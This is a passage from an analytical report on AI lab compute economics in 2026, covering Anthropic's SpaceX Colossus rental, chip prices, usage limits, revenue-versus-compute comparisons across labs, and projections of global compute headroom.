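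The lab may pay less than smaller customers do. Before late November, SpaceX charged small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for a Blackwell chip, while Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12, according to Parekh. A tenant that takes a whole data centre saves the owner from having to find hundreds of smaller ones. Google's rate of roughly $11 an hour was about twice the spot price when Dwarkesh Patel compared them, but by autumn smaller renters were paying more than Google.

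A late bidder can also end up with worse chips. Axios reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was locking up the best supply. Anthropic reduces this problem with software that sends each job to a suitable chip, whether a Trainium, a TPU or a GPU from Nvidia or AMD. According to Forlini, the company told investors that the system took "years of significant investment" to build. A lab that can use four kinds of chip can look for spare capacity in more places, but a rival that starts building such software during a shortage will finish too late to benefit.

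### The SpaceX deal

Anthropic's largest source of compute at short notice is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which is also a competitor because it develops the Grok models. SpaceX runs the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

By June, Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and the newer Colossus II. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic paid less than the full $1.25 billion a month while the capacity came online in May and June, and during the first three months neither company could give the 90 days' notice required to end the deal.

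The monthly fee works out to about $5.27 per chip per hour. At the earlier figure of $10 billion a year per gigawatt, an H100 rents for about $1.65 an hour and a GB200 for about $2.39. Anthropic was therefore paying SpaceX roughly two to three times the price of long-term capacity, depending on the mix of chips. This rough comparison suggests that "significantly more" in the filing could mean double.

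Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short notice period. SpaceX told American regulators that it could easily find other customers during the shortage, or use the chips for its own models. A supplier that expects rental prices to rise has good reason to want a short notice period, and prices did rise over the summer.

The two companies signed new terms between then and October:

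| | June terms | October terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Planned end | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| Earliest exit for either side | early November 2026 | early April and late May 2027, under two agreements |

Anthropic expects the full capacity in December 2026. The new payment covers more chips, but neither company has said how many, so the change in price per chip cannot be calculated from the increase. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all compute in the third quarter.

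SpaceX has come to depend heavily on this business. Its accounts show that one unnamed customer paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, or 34.5 per cent of its revenue. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, which spent nearly the same amount, $5.0 billion, on short-term compute. If these are the same payments, Anthropic bought nearly all of its short-term compute from a single competitor.

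Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that renting compute to the two companies now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Musk has told engineers that wasting GPUs can get them fired, and has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, an image and video generator. Each hour SpaceX runs Grok on a chip, it gives up the rent that Anthropic or Google would have paid. Because Anthropic can earn more from the chip than SpaceX can, both gain when SpaceX rents it to Anthropic.

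Renting compute from a competitor changes the ratio of the two labs' compute more than buying the same amount in newly made chips. Suppose Lab A has 100 units and Lab B has 50. If Lab A buys 20 new units, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4. If it rents 20 from Lab B instead, it has 120 units to Lab B's 30, and the ratio rises to 4.

SpaceX gave up less than that example suggests, at least at first. It kept Colossus II for training Grok 5 while renting out Colossus 1, so it may have had few good uses for much of the older site. The deal also didn't reduce OpenAI's compute. It shows that a lab with high revenue can rent a weaker competitor's chips, but only if the competitor is willing, and a close rival might refuse at any price.

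The supply is also insecure. In its filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own compute needs first, or use what they learn about Anthropic's business to compete with it. SpaceX poses the same risks once the fixed periods end.

In November the companies gave conflicting accounts of how long the deal would last. Anthropic's managers told analysts that it would not run past the middle of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk replied that Anthropic wanted to rent far more compute and had told him the deal would very probably continue. Anthropic was selling shares that month and wanted investors to expect better margins, while Musk wanted SpaceX's investors to expect steady rental income.

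Anthropic's account fits its stated plan to replace short-term compute with cheaper leased capacity from its Anthropic Direct programme. But if its partners finish their sites late, Anthropic will need SpaceX's capacity for longer than its managers intended in November.

### Older chips

Older chips are useful in a shortage because they are already installed in buildings that have power, but they are poor value at 2026 prices. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, and a B200 has more than twice as much. In late November, compute equivalent to one H100 cost $6.53 an hour on H200s and less than $4.60 on B200s.

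Buyers may have been paying for memory more than for arithmetic, because a large model needs a lot of memory to serve many customers at once. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, 73% of the B200's 192, and in late November it rented for 72% of the B200's price. The match may be a coincidence, since the H200 had rented for 64% of the B200's price in April.

Labs therefore have reason to give up their oldest rented chips first. SemiAnalysis reported in November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23 per cent below Ornn's late-November price. At that rate the cluster would cost about $180 million a month, or 6 per cent of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX under the October terms, so the decision is only weak evidence that Anthropic needs less compute overall.

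Rents on old chips will probably face more downward pressure in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. SpaceX's new chips also arrive that year, so it has good reason to sign customers for its old ones early.

### Cheaper models and higher prices

A lab that cannot get more chips can try to serve more customers with each one, without waiting for a factory or substation to be built. It can answer easy questions with a smaller model, process many requests together, or store results it would otherwise recompute. If it cuts the compute per request by a quarter, it can serve a third more requests on the same chips.

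Much of the benefit has gone to customers. Labs charge business users by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent after late August while B200 rents rose 48 per cent. A lab paying the new rent would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to earn the same revenue per dollar of rent. A lab with a fixed long-term rent would have needed nearly twice as many.

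In theory, a lab that is short of chips should raise prices. Suppose it can serve 100 units of demand, customers want 120 at $1 per unit, and they cut their use by 1.5 per cent for each one per cent rise in price. Raising the price by 13 per cent reduces demand to 100, and the lab earns $113 instead of $100 from the same chips.

But Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter, and cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Competition seems to have been intense across the market. Paid token use rose 79 per cent from October to November, but the average price fell 39 per cent and total spending rose only 8 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of the fall in average price came from customers moving to cheaper models, so it overstates how far labs cut the price of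 any one model. Still, a lab with a close competitor cannot easily pass a rise in GPU rents on to customers, because the competitor may have enough compute under old contracts to keep its own prices down.

### Limiting customers' use

Usage limits are the bluntest option. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee has no reason to use less when chips are scarce, so the lab has to set a cap. When Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and could use it to attract Anthropic's frustrated customers.

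A cap that applies only at peak hours is less restrictive than one that applies all day. A lab needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and many of them would sit idle at night if it used them only for customers. Anthropic schedules some of its training around the peaks. Suppose customers need 80 of a lab's 100 chips for ten hours a day and only 40 for the other fourteen. If the lab always reserves 80 chips for customers, research gets 480 chip-hours a day. If it lends the idle chips to researchers off-peak, research gets 1,040. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a large training run needs thousands of connected chips without constant interruptions.

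### Customers or research

Compute and revenue limit each other. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill was roughly double its sales in the first half of 2025 but only 55 per cent of sales in the first half of 2026. Sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered. A lab can sell more from the same chips until they are fully used. To grow further, it needs more chips, more efficient models, or compute taken from its researchers.

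Researchers have most of it. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, so each dollar spent that way supported more than $5 of revenue. Take a lab with 100 units of compute at $1 each, 30 for customers and 70 for research, and suppose demand rises by half. Each unit that serves customers brings in $5, and extra units rent at short notice for $2. Tadepalli's formula, with labour unchanged, gives the pace of research:

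| Choice | Units for customers | Units for research | Revenue minus compute cost | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the new customers away | 30 | 70 | $50 | 1.00 |
| Move 15 units from research | 45 | 55 | $125 | 0.90 |
| Rent 15 units at short notice | 45 | 70 | $95 | 1.00 |

Renting costs the lab $30 more than moving chips from research, but avoids a 10 per cent slowdown in its research. That can be a good deal even at double the normal price, which helps to explain why Anthropic accepted a lower margin. If nobody has chips to rent out, the lab must choose between the options in the first two rows. It can earn another $75 now and train less, but it cannot spend that money on more research compute until new capacity opens.

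In 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator. Making video takes far more computing than answering a typical text question, so the closure freed chips for ChatGPT, business customers or research. The closure is imperfect evidence of a chip shortage, because a company might also close an expensive product that too few people pay for.

Anthropic's usage limits are stronger evidence, since paying customers wanted more than they could get. The company kept most of its compute for research even while turning their requests away. But subscribers who reach a limit have already paid for the month, so serving them more would have brought in little extra money right away. Anthropic has the most reason to rent chips at SpaceX's prices to serve business customers that pay by the token, because refusing them would cost it revenue immediately.

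## Revenue and compute compared across companies

Anthropic has earned more than OpenAI since the spring of 2026, but in the months that followed Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, limited its customers' usage because it lacked chips. This suggests that a revenue lead does not quickly become a compute lead. The two labs' figures since 2023 give some idea of how slow the conversion is, and Google, xAI and the Chinese AI companies show that revenue and compute can be only loosely connected.

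### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April 2026, which taekim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The figure for Anthropic's annual revenue comes from its share-offering filing, which Parekh summarises in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026). The table calculates OpenAI's run rates up to 2025 by subtracting Anthropic's run rate from the combined totals in You and Bye.

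| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI run-rate revenue, year-end | $2.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $21 billion | about $70 billion (November) | You and Bye, by subtraction; press reports for November |
| Anthropic run-rate revenue, year-end | about $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $81 billion (November) | the same; 2023 interpolated from annual revenue |
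| OpenAI revenue | – | – | $13.1 billion | – | audited accounts that reached the press (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Anthropic revenue | $0.04 billion | $0.39 billion | $4.6 billion | $33.3 billion (nine months) | company filing |
| OpenAI compute spending | – | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $50 billion (plan) | press reports; plan from its president's testimony (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic compute spending | $0.43 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $18.8 billion (nine months) | Josh You for 2023; press reports, give or take 20%, for 2024–25; filing for 2026 |
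| OpenAI power, year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW (forecast) | own disclosure; a 10% chance that it includes cooling (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic power, year-end | – | – | 1.4 GW | 3–4 GW or 5–6 GW (forecasts) | a rival's estimate; plausible range for 2025 of 1.0–1.9 GW |
| OpenAI H100-equivalents, year-end | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.74 million | – | 90% ranges: 276,000–485,000 for 2024, 1.25–2.19 million for 2025 |
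| Anthropic H100-equivalents, year-end | – | 209,000 | 1.19 million | – | 90% ranges: 145,000–298,000 for 2024, 0.84–1.72 million for 2025 |

The 2024 chip counts are a weak basis for comparison because Epoch AI derived OpenAI's from power and Anthropic's from cloud spending. When it applied the spending method to OpenAI as well, it got 506,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 from 1.8 to 2.4 times Anthropic's. For the end of 2025, the two methods give similar counts for OpenAI, 1.64 million and 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

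In November 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a ninetyfold increase in a little over three years. Its spending rose 5.8-fold in 2024 but only 2.7-fold in 2025, close to OpenAI's 2.4-fold, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was four times its level a year earlier. Most of Anthropic's recent gain on OpenAI in spending therefore dates from 2026, when Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

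Both labs' spending is growing faster than the supply of new AI chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Unless prices rise enough to absorb the difference, the labs' share of new compute has to increase.

### When Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's

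Anthropic's revenue run rate passed OpenAI's around the end of March 2026. It rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter. According to You and Bye, the two labs' combined run rate was about $55 billion by the end of the quarter, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI.

Measured by quarterly revenue instead of run rate, Anthropic probably passed OpenAI slightly later, in the second quarter. Anthropic earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter, while OpenAI's run rate rose from $21 billion to $25 billion, which implies revenue of about $5.7 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion. OpenAI probably earned less than $10 billion, since its run rate passed $40 billion only around July.

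Anthropic and OpenAI also count cloud sales differently. If a customer buys $100 of Claude usage through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and records Amazon's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20 per cent cut when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, so a $100 sale would have added $20 to its revenue. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has received no share of those sales since it renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April 2026.

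Epoch AI estimates that about $1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through other companies' clouds and that Anthropic passed $360 million of it back to them. Leaving out the clouds' share would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 per cent. Counting only 20 per cent of each cloud sale, as OpenAI did, would lower it by about 18 per cent. If the same proportions held in 2026, they would change the comparison as follows:

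| Anthropic's run rate | As reported | Without the clouds' share | Counted as OpenAI did | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion | $28 billion | $25 billion | about $25 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | $60 billion | $53 billion | over $40 billion |
| Late November 2026 | $81 billion | $75 billion | $67 billion | about $70 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was ahead in the summer under any accounting method. The choice of method moves the date when Anthropic took the lead from March to about April, and it could change which company was ahead in November. Anthropic's lead may have lasted only about eight months.

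Anthropic's figures are consistent with each other. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, lies between the run rates reported for July and November and implies growth of 5 or 6 per cent a month. OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. Its run rate would have had to grow by roughly 15 per cent a month to rise from just over $40 billion to $70 billion by late November, compared with an average of about 10 per cent a month over the previous year. Its sales may have accelerated, or the two reports may define run rate differently.

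### Whether Anthropic's compute has caught up

Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in compute before it led in revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily that year, it passed that level around the end of September, which puts Anthropic about three months behind. Anthropic was also about three months behind in H100-equivalents, down from five or six months at the end of 2024. In annual spending it was a full year behind, since it spent $6.8 billion in 2025, as much as OpenAI spent in 2024.

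Forecasts disagree about how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic will have at the end of 2026. In its April memo, OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts by then and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI's internal forecast for itself was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 at the end of the year, steady growth would give it about 4.8 gigawatts at the end of 2026, or 1.2 to 1.6 times Anthropic's capacity. But some outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, and it wrote the memo before Anthropic rented SpaceX's data centres.

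Spending provides a rough check on estimates of compute capacity. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was spending about $11.4 billion a year on 1.4 gigawatts, or $8.1 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's annual totals suggest a rate of about $24.4 billion a year on 1.9 gigawatts, or $12.8 billion per gigawatt. If Anthropic paid the same price in the third quarter of 2026, except for paying double for the $5.0 billion of compute it rented at short notice, its spending would have paid for about 3.6 gigawatts. If OpenAI's spending rose steadily through 2026 at its pace of tripling each year, $13.7 billion of its planned $50 billion would fall in the third quarter, enough for about 4.3 gigawatts at its late-2025 price.

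On these assumptions, OpenAI still had about 1.2 times as much compute capacity as Anthropic in the summer, down from 1.4 times at the end of 2025. If Anthropic paid triple for short-term compute, the ratio would be 1.3. The estimate is too rough to rule out a tie, but it provides no evidence that Anthropic's 1.6-to-1 lead in revenue had given it a lead in compute.

As Anthropic's revenue grew, its orders for compute rose much faster than its supply of running chips. In December 2025 it told investors it planned to spend $180 billion on renting servers by 2029. By September 2026 it had announced agreements worth up to $517 billion over about a decade, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, which relays an analysis by The Information. The two totals cover different periods, but the increase is far too large for that alone to explain. One of the biggest agreements,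 a ten-year contract with Amazon, came in April 2026, within weeks of Anthropic passing OpenAI in revenue. It covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), but only about 1 gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips was due to be running by the end of 2026.

Anthropic's compute usually arrives 12 to 18 months after it is ordered, so orders from April 2026 should arrive between April and October 2027. Growth rates in spending also suggest a date in that range. OpenAI was spending about 1.4 times as much as Anthropic in the third quarter, on the assumption above, and Anthropic's spending grows by a third relative to OpenAI's each year. At that rate, Anthropic would match OpenAI's spending in the autumn of 2027, about a year and a half after it matched OpenAI's revenue.

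### Other explanations for the labs' compute

Investors funded most of Anthropic's early compute. The company spent $10.60 on compute for each dollar of revenue in 2023, $6.50 in 2024 and $1.50 in 2025. The figure first fell below a dollar in 2026. OpenAI spent about $1.25 per dollar of revenue in 2025. According to Parekh, Anthropic raised $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026, even though its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash.

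However, investors do respond to revenue. According to a Bloomberg report that Axios relayed in April 2026, OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. Revenue may therefore affect compute mainly through investors' expectations of future revenue. If so, this year's revenue lead is a poor guide to how much each lab can spend, and forecasts of revenue growth matter more.

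Earlier contracts help to explain why OpenAI kept its compute lead in 2026 after losing its revenue lead, but not why its compute lead had been so small relative to its earlier revenue lead. In the second half of 2024, when the labs were ordering much of the compute they would use at the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning over five times as much as Anthropic. At the end of 2025, it had only about one and a half times as much compute.

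*Cheaper chips* account for some of that difference. Dividing each lab's spending rate at the end of 2025 by its chip count gives a price of about $1.10 per H100-equivalent per hour for Anthropic and $1.60 for OpenAI. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic's spending would have bought about 820,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.19 million, and OpenAI would have had 2.1 times as much compute as Anthropic instead of 1.5 times. The discount is plausible, since Anthropic relied heavily on Trainium chips and TPUs. But Anthropic's chip count is so uncertain that its price could have been from about $0.75 to $1.55, so the discount might be close to zero.

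The labs' managers seem to have expected a difference in server efficiency to persist. Muppidi reports in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* that OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028, and that its plans diverged from Anthropic's. Server efficiency also depends on how much revenue a lab earns from its chips, so the difference can't be attributed to chip prices alone.

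A chip shortage that held back sales would make revenue depend on compute, rather than the reverse, but it cannot explain Anthropic's growth up to the spring of 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to more than $2. OpenAI had more compute throughout and grew more slowly, so the popularity of Anthropic's coding products must explain much more of its growth than its chip supply does.

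By April 2026, though, Anthropic was limiting its customers' use. According to Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, Amodei said in May that the company could grow 80-fold that year and that the growth had sharply increased its need for compute. The company had not planned for demand on that scale. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cites a forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would together spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running their models. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion, which would have left about $15 billion for Anthropic, but Anthropic had already spent $18.8 billion by the end of September.

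From the spring onwards, Anthropic's revenue probably understated demand for its products, and its revenue lead would have been larger with more chips. OpenAI told its investors in the April memo that compute was "now a product constraint" and that it would benefit from its own capacity. OpenAI appeared to have caught up in revenue by November, which fits that prediction, although better models or lower prices could have had the same effect.

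### How much two companies can show

Any two quantities that grow several-fold each year will look closely correlated, so the steep rise in the labs' revenue and compute from 2023 is almost no evidence that one caused the other. The ratio of one lab's revenue or compute to another's is more useful, because growth common to both labs cancels out.

Chip estimates for both labs are available for only two year-ends, 2024 and 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI's lead in run-rate revenue fell from 5.5 times to 2.3 times, and its lead in compute fell from 1.8 times to 1.5 times. On these estimates, each 10 per cent fall in relative revenue went with a fall of about 3 per cent in relative compute. But the chip counts are uncertain enough that the compute lead may not have changed, and with Epoch AI's alternative figure for 2024, it fell nearly twice as fast. One change between two companies also cannot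 separate the effect of revenue from the effects of fundraising, chip choice and timing.

Anthropic bought $2.5 billion of compute in 2024 on $386 million of revenue, so a lab does not need high revenue to get a lot of compute. If OpenAI still had more compute in the summer of 2026, the highest earner does not always have the most compute. A few companies are enough to disprove a general rule, but these cases don't show how much compute an extra billion dollars of revenue buys. A better estimate would need quarterly capacity figures from both labs through 2027, and OpenAI has not yet published accounts as detailed as Anthropic's.

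Labs that get their money from elsewhere provide a further comparison. Epoch AI estimated the compute of five labs at the end of 2025, and dividing by run-rate revenue shows how much each had for every billion dollars it earned:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Per $1 billion of run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 83,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | no separate revenue |
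| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 132,000 |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | no separate revenue |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | more than 600,000 |

### Google

Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, DeepMind's compute grew almost fourfold during the year, from 420,000 H100-equivalents to 1.58 million. Google's advertising, search and cloud businesses paid for this compute, so DeepMind did not need revenue from AI customers to fund it.

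Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a category of expenses that mostly covers shared AI research. It grew from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. The category also includes some legal, personnel and charitable costs, and it may leave out research closely tied to a product. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, about $8 billion of it on compute. DeepMind's compute is much cheaper, so Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind had more research compute than OpenAI.

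Google's supply was still growing quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is double the computing power shipped in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. DeepMind gets only part of the increase.

DeepMind's share depends on how much Google's managers think the AI race is worth. In 2023 they saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of Google's search business, which gave them a strong reason to spend before any AI revenue arrived. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that, despite this spending, DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents, which accounted for much of the year's revenue growth.

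### xAI

xAI, the developer of Grok, is the clearest case of a company with a lot of compute and little revenue. It had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half as many as Anthropic, but its run-rate revenue was below $1 billion before it became part of SpaceX. Per dollar of revenue, it had over four times as much compute as Anthropic and seven times as much as OpenAI.

xAI got its chips through investors and Musk's willingness to build quickly, but it had too few customers to use them fully. In 2026 SpaceX rented much of the capacity to Anthropic. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business, according to *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026).

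Over about two years, some of the compute that xAI had bought without revenue ended up with a lab that had plenty of revenue. This is some of the best evidence that revenue attracts compute. But SpaceX is still competing. It was aiming to expand Colossus II to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice xAI's total at the end of 2025.

### Chinese companies

Chinese technology companies cannot freely turn their money into compute, because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That would be roughly $10 billion a year at the two labs' August run rate. Some of the six, such as Alibaba and Tencent, could also draw on far more revenue from shopping, games and advertising.

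As a result, some of their budgets have gone unspent. In November 2025, Tencent told investors that its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because AI chips were hard to get. In an ordinary shortage, a lab could have offered more money, but these chips would still have needed an export licence at any price.

Nvidia's licensed sales to China have been small and unpredictable. In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. It agreed to grant licences that summer, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia said in February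 2026 that it had not yet earned anything from those sales. The American government was limiting what Chinese companies could buy in order to slow their progress, while the Chinese government was doing so partly to protect demand for domestic chips.

Chinese companies can avoid some of these limits by renting chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres that had Nvidia chips. American rules restricted exporting chips much more tightly than renting them in a third country. A Chinese company that rents this way competes with other tenants on price, so it can convert revenue into compute much as a Western lab does, but a change in American policy could end the arrangement.

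Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to imported AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked. If each chip had matched an H100, a year's output at that level would have equalled about a ninth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

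The gap was still large a year later. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus II. China has abundant energy, so power is a smaller obstacle there than in much of the United States, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

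One large site is weak evidence of a country's total compute, and Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the difference in data centres. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models on a measure of cybersecurity skills.

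## Whether scarcity entrenches the leader

A shortage could protect the lab with the most compute. Rivals might find no chips left to buy, the leader might buy chips partly to keep rivals from getting them, or AI might start improving itself faster than anyone can build new capacity. In each case, a rival with higher revenue would find it harder to catch up.

### How much compute is left to take

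Headroom is the part of the world's AI compute that the leading labs do not yet use and could bid for. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. By then chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but not all were running. About 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

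Epoch AI's median estimates for the five labs, published in September, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 per cent of an installed total of 16 million but 51 per cent of 12 million, so the labs' share is less than half only if cloud companies install chips fairly quickly. Much of the remaining compute probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models that anyone can download, and the systems that recommend posts and videos.

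Epoch AI illustrates how fast the headroom could go. Two labs start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. Starting from a world total of 100 units, the path looks like this:

| Year | World compute | The two labs' compute | Their share of the total | Their share of that year's new compute |
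|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

To quadruple their compute again in the sixth year, the labs would have to add 61,440 units, but the world would add only 48,600. Even if they took every chip in existence, their compute would grow just 3.6-fold that year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the world total.

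To keep the labs growing fourfold a year at that point, chip production would have to grow fourfold a year too. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year, so spending would have to roughly triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

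### How soon the headroom could run out

The first year of Epoch AI's illustration is close to what happened. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel said in August, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to 许, in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Patel expects their share of new compute to reach 70 to 80 per cent by 2028. Epoch AI's illustration reaches that share a year later.

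In Patel's arithmetic, as set out in the newsletter The AI Corner, world capacity in gigawatts doubles each year and the two labs' capacity triples, so their share grows by half each year. At Epoch AI's rates, it grows by a third. Their share would rise from 20 per cent at the end of 2025 to 68 per cent at the end of 2028 at Patel's rates, compared with 47 per cent at Epoch AI's.

The labs' headroom depends as much on growth in the world's total AI computing capacity as on their own growth. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in new chips, as measured by You, is slower, at 2.5-fold a year. If growth in the total slows to that rate and the labs keep quadrupling, they would run out of headroom in 3.4 years instead of 5.6.

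Anthropic's plans suggest slower growth. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, charts 5 gigawatts of capacity for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and more than 15 for 2028. Anthropic's capacity would less than double in both 2027 and 2028, so its share would start to fall in 2027 if world capacity doubles. Patel expects each of the two labs to pass 50 gigawatts in 2028. Anthropic still has time to order more for that year, but to reach 50 gigawatts it would need more than three times the capacity it had planned as of October.

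The labs can afford to outbid most other users. Patel puts the basic cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Anthropic's accounts suggest only about $18 million for each megawatt it uses. The two figures agree if Patel's covers only the chips that serve customers, since less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving customers. According to 许, companies that build data centres, such as SpaceX and Meta, now ask the labs for $25 million to $50 million per megawatt.

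Some of the headroom is not for sale at those prices. Epoch AI notes that long-term cloud contracts cover much of it. Meta also uses its own chips to improve recommendations, which may add tens of billions of dollars a year to its revenue. A lab can buy out other tenants, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but only where the owner would rather rent out the chips than use them.

### What a follower has to spend

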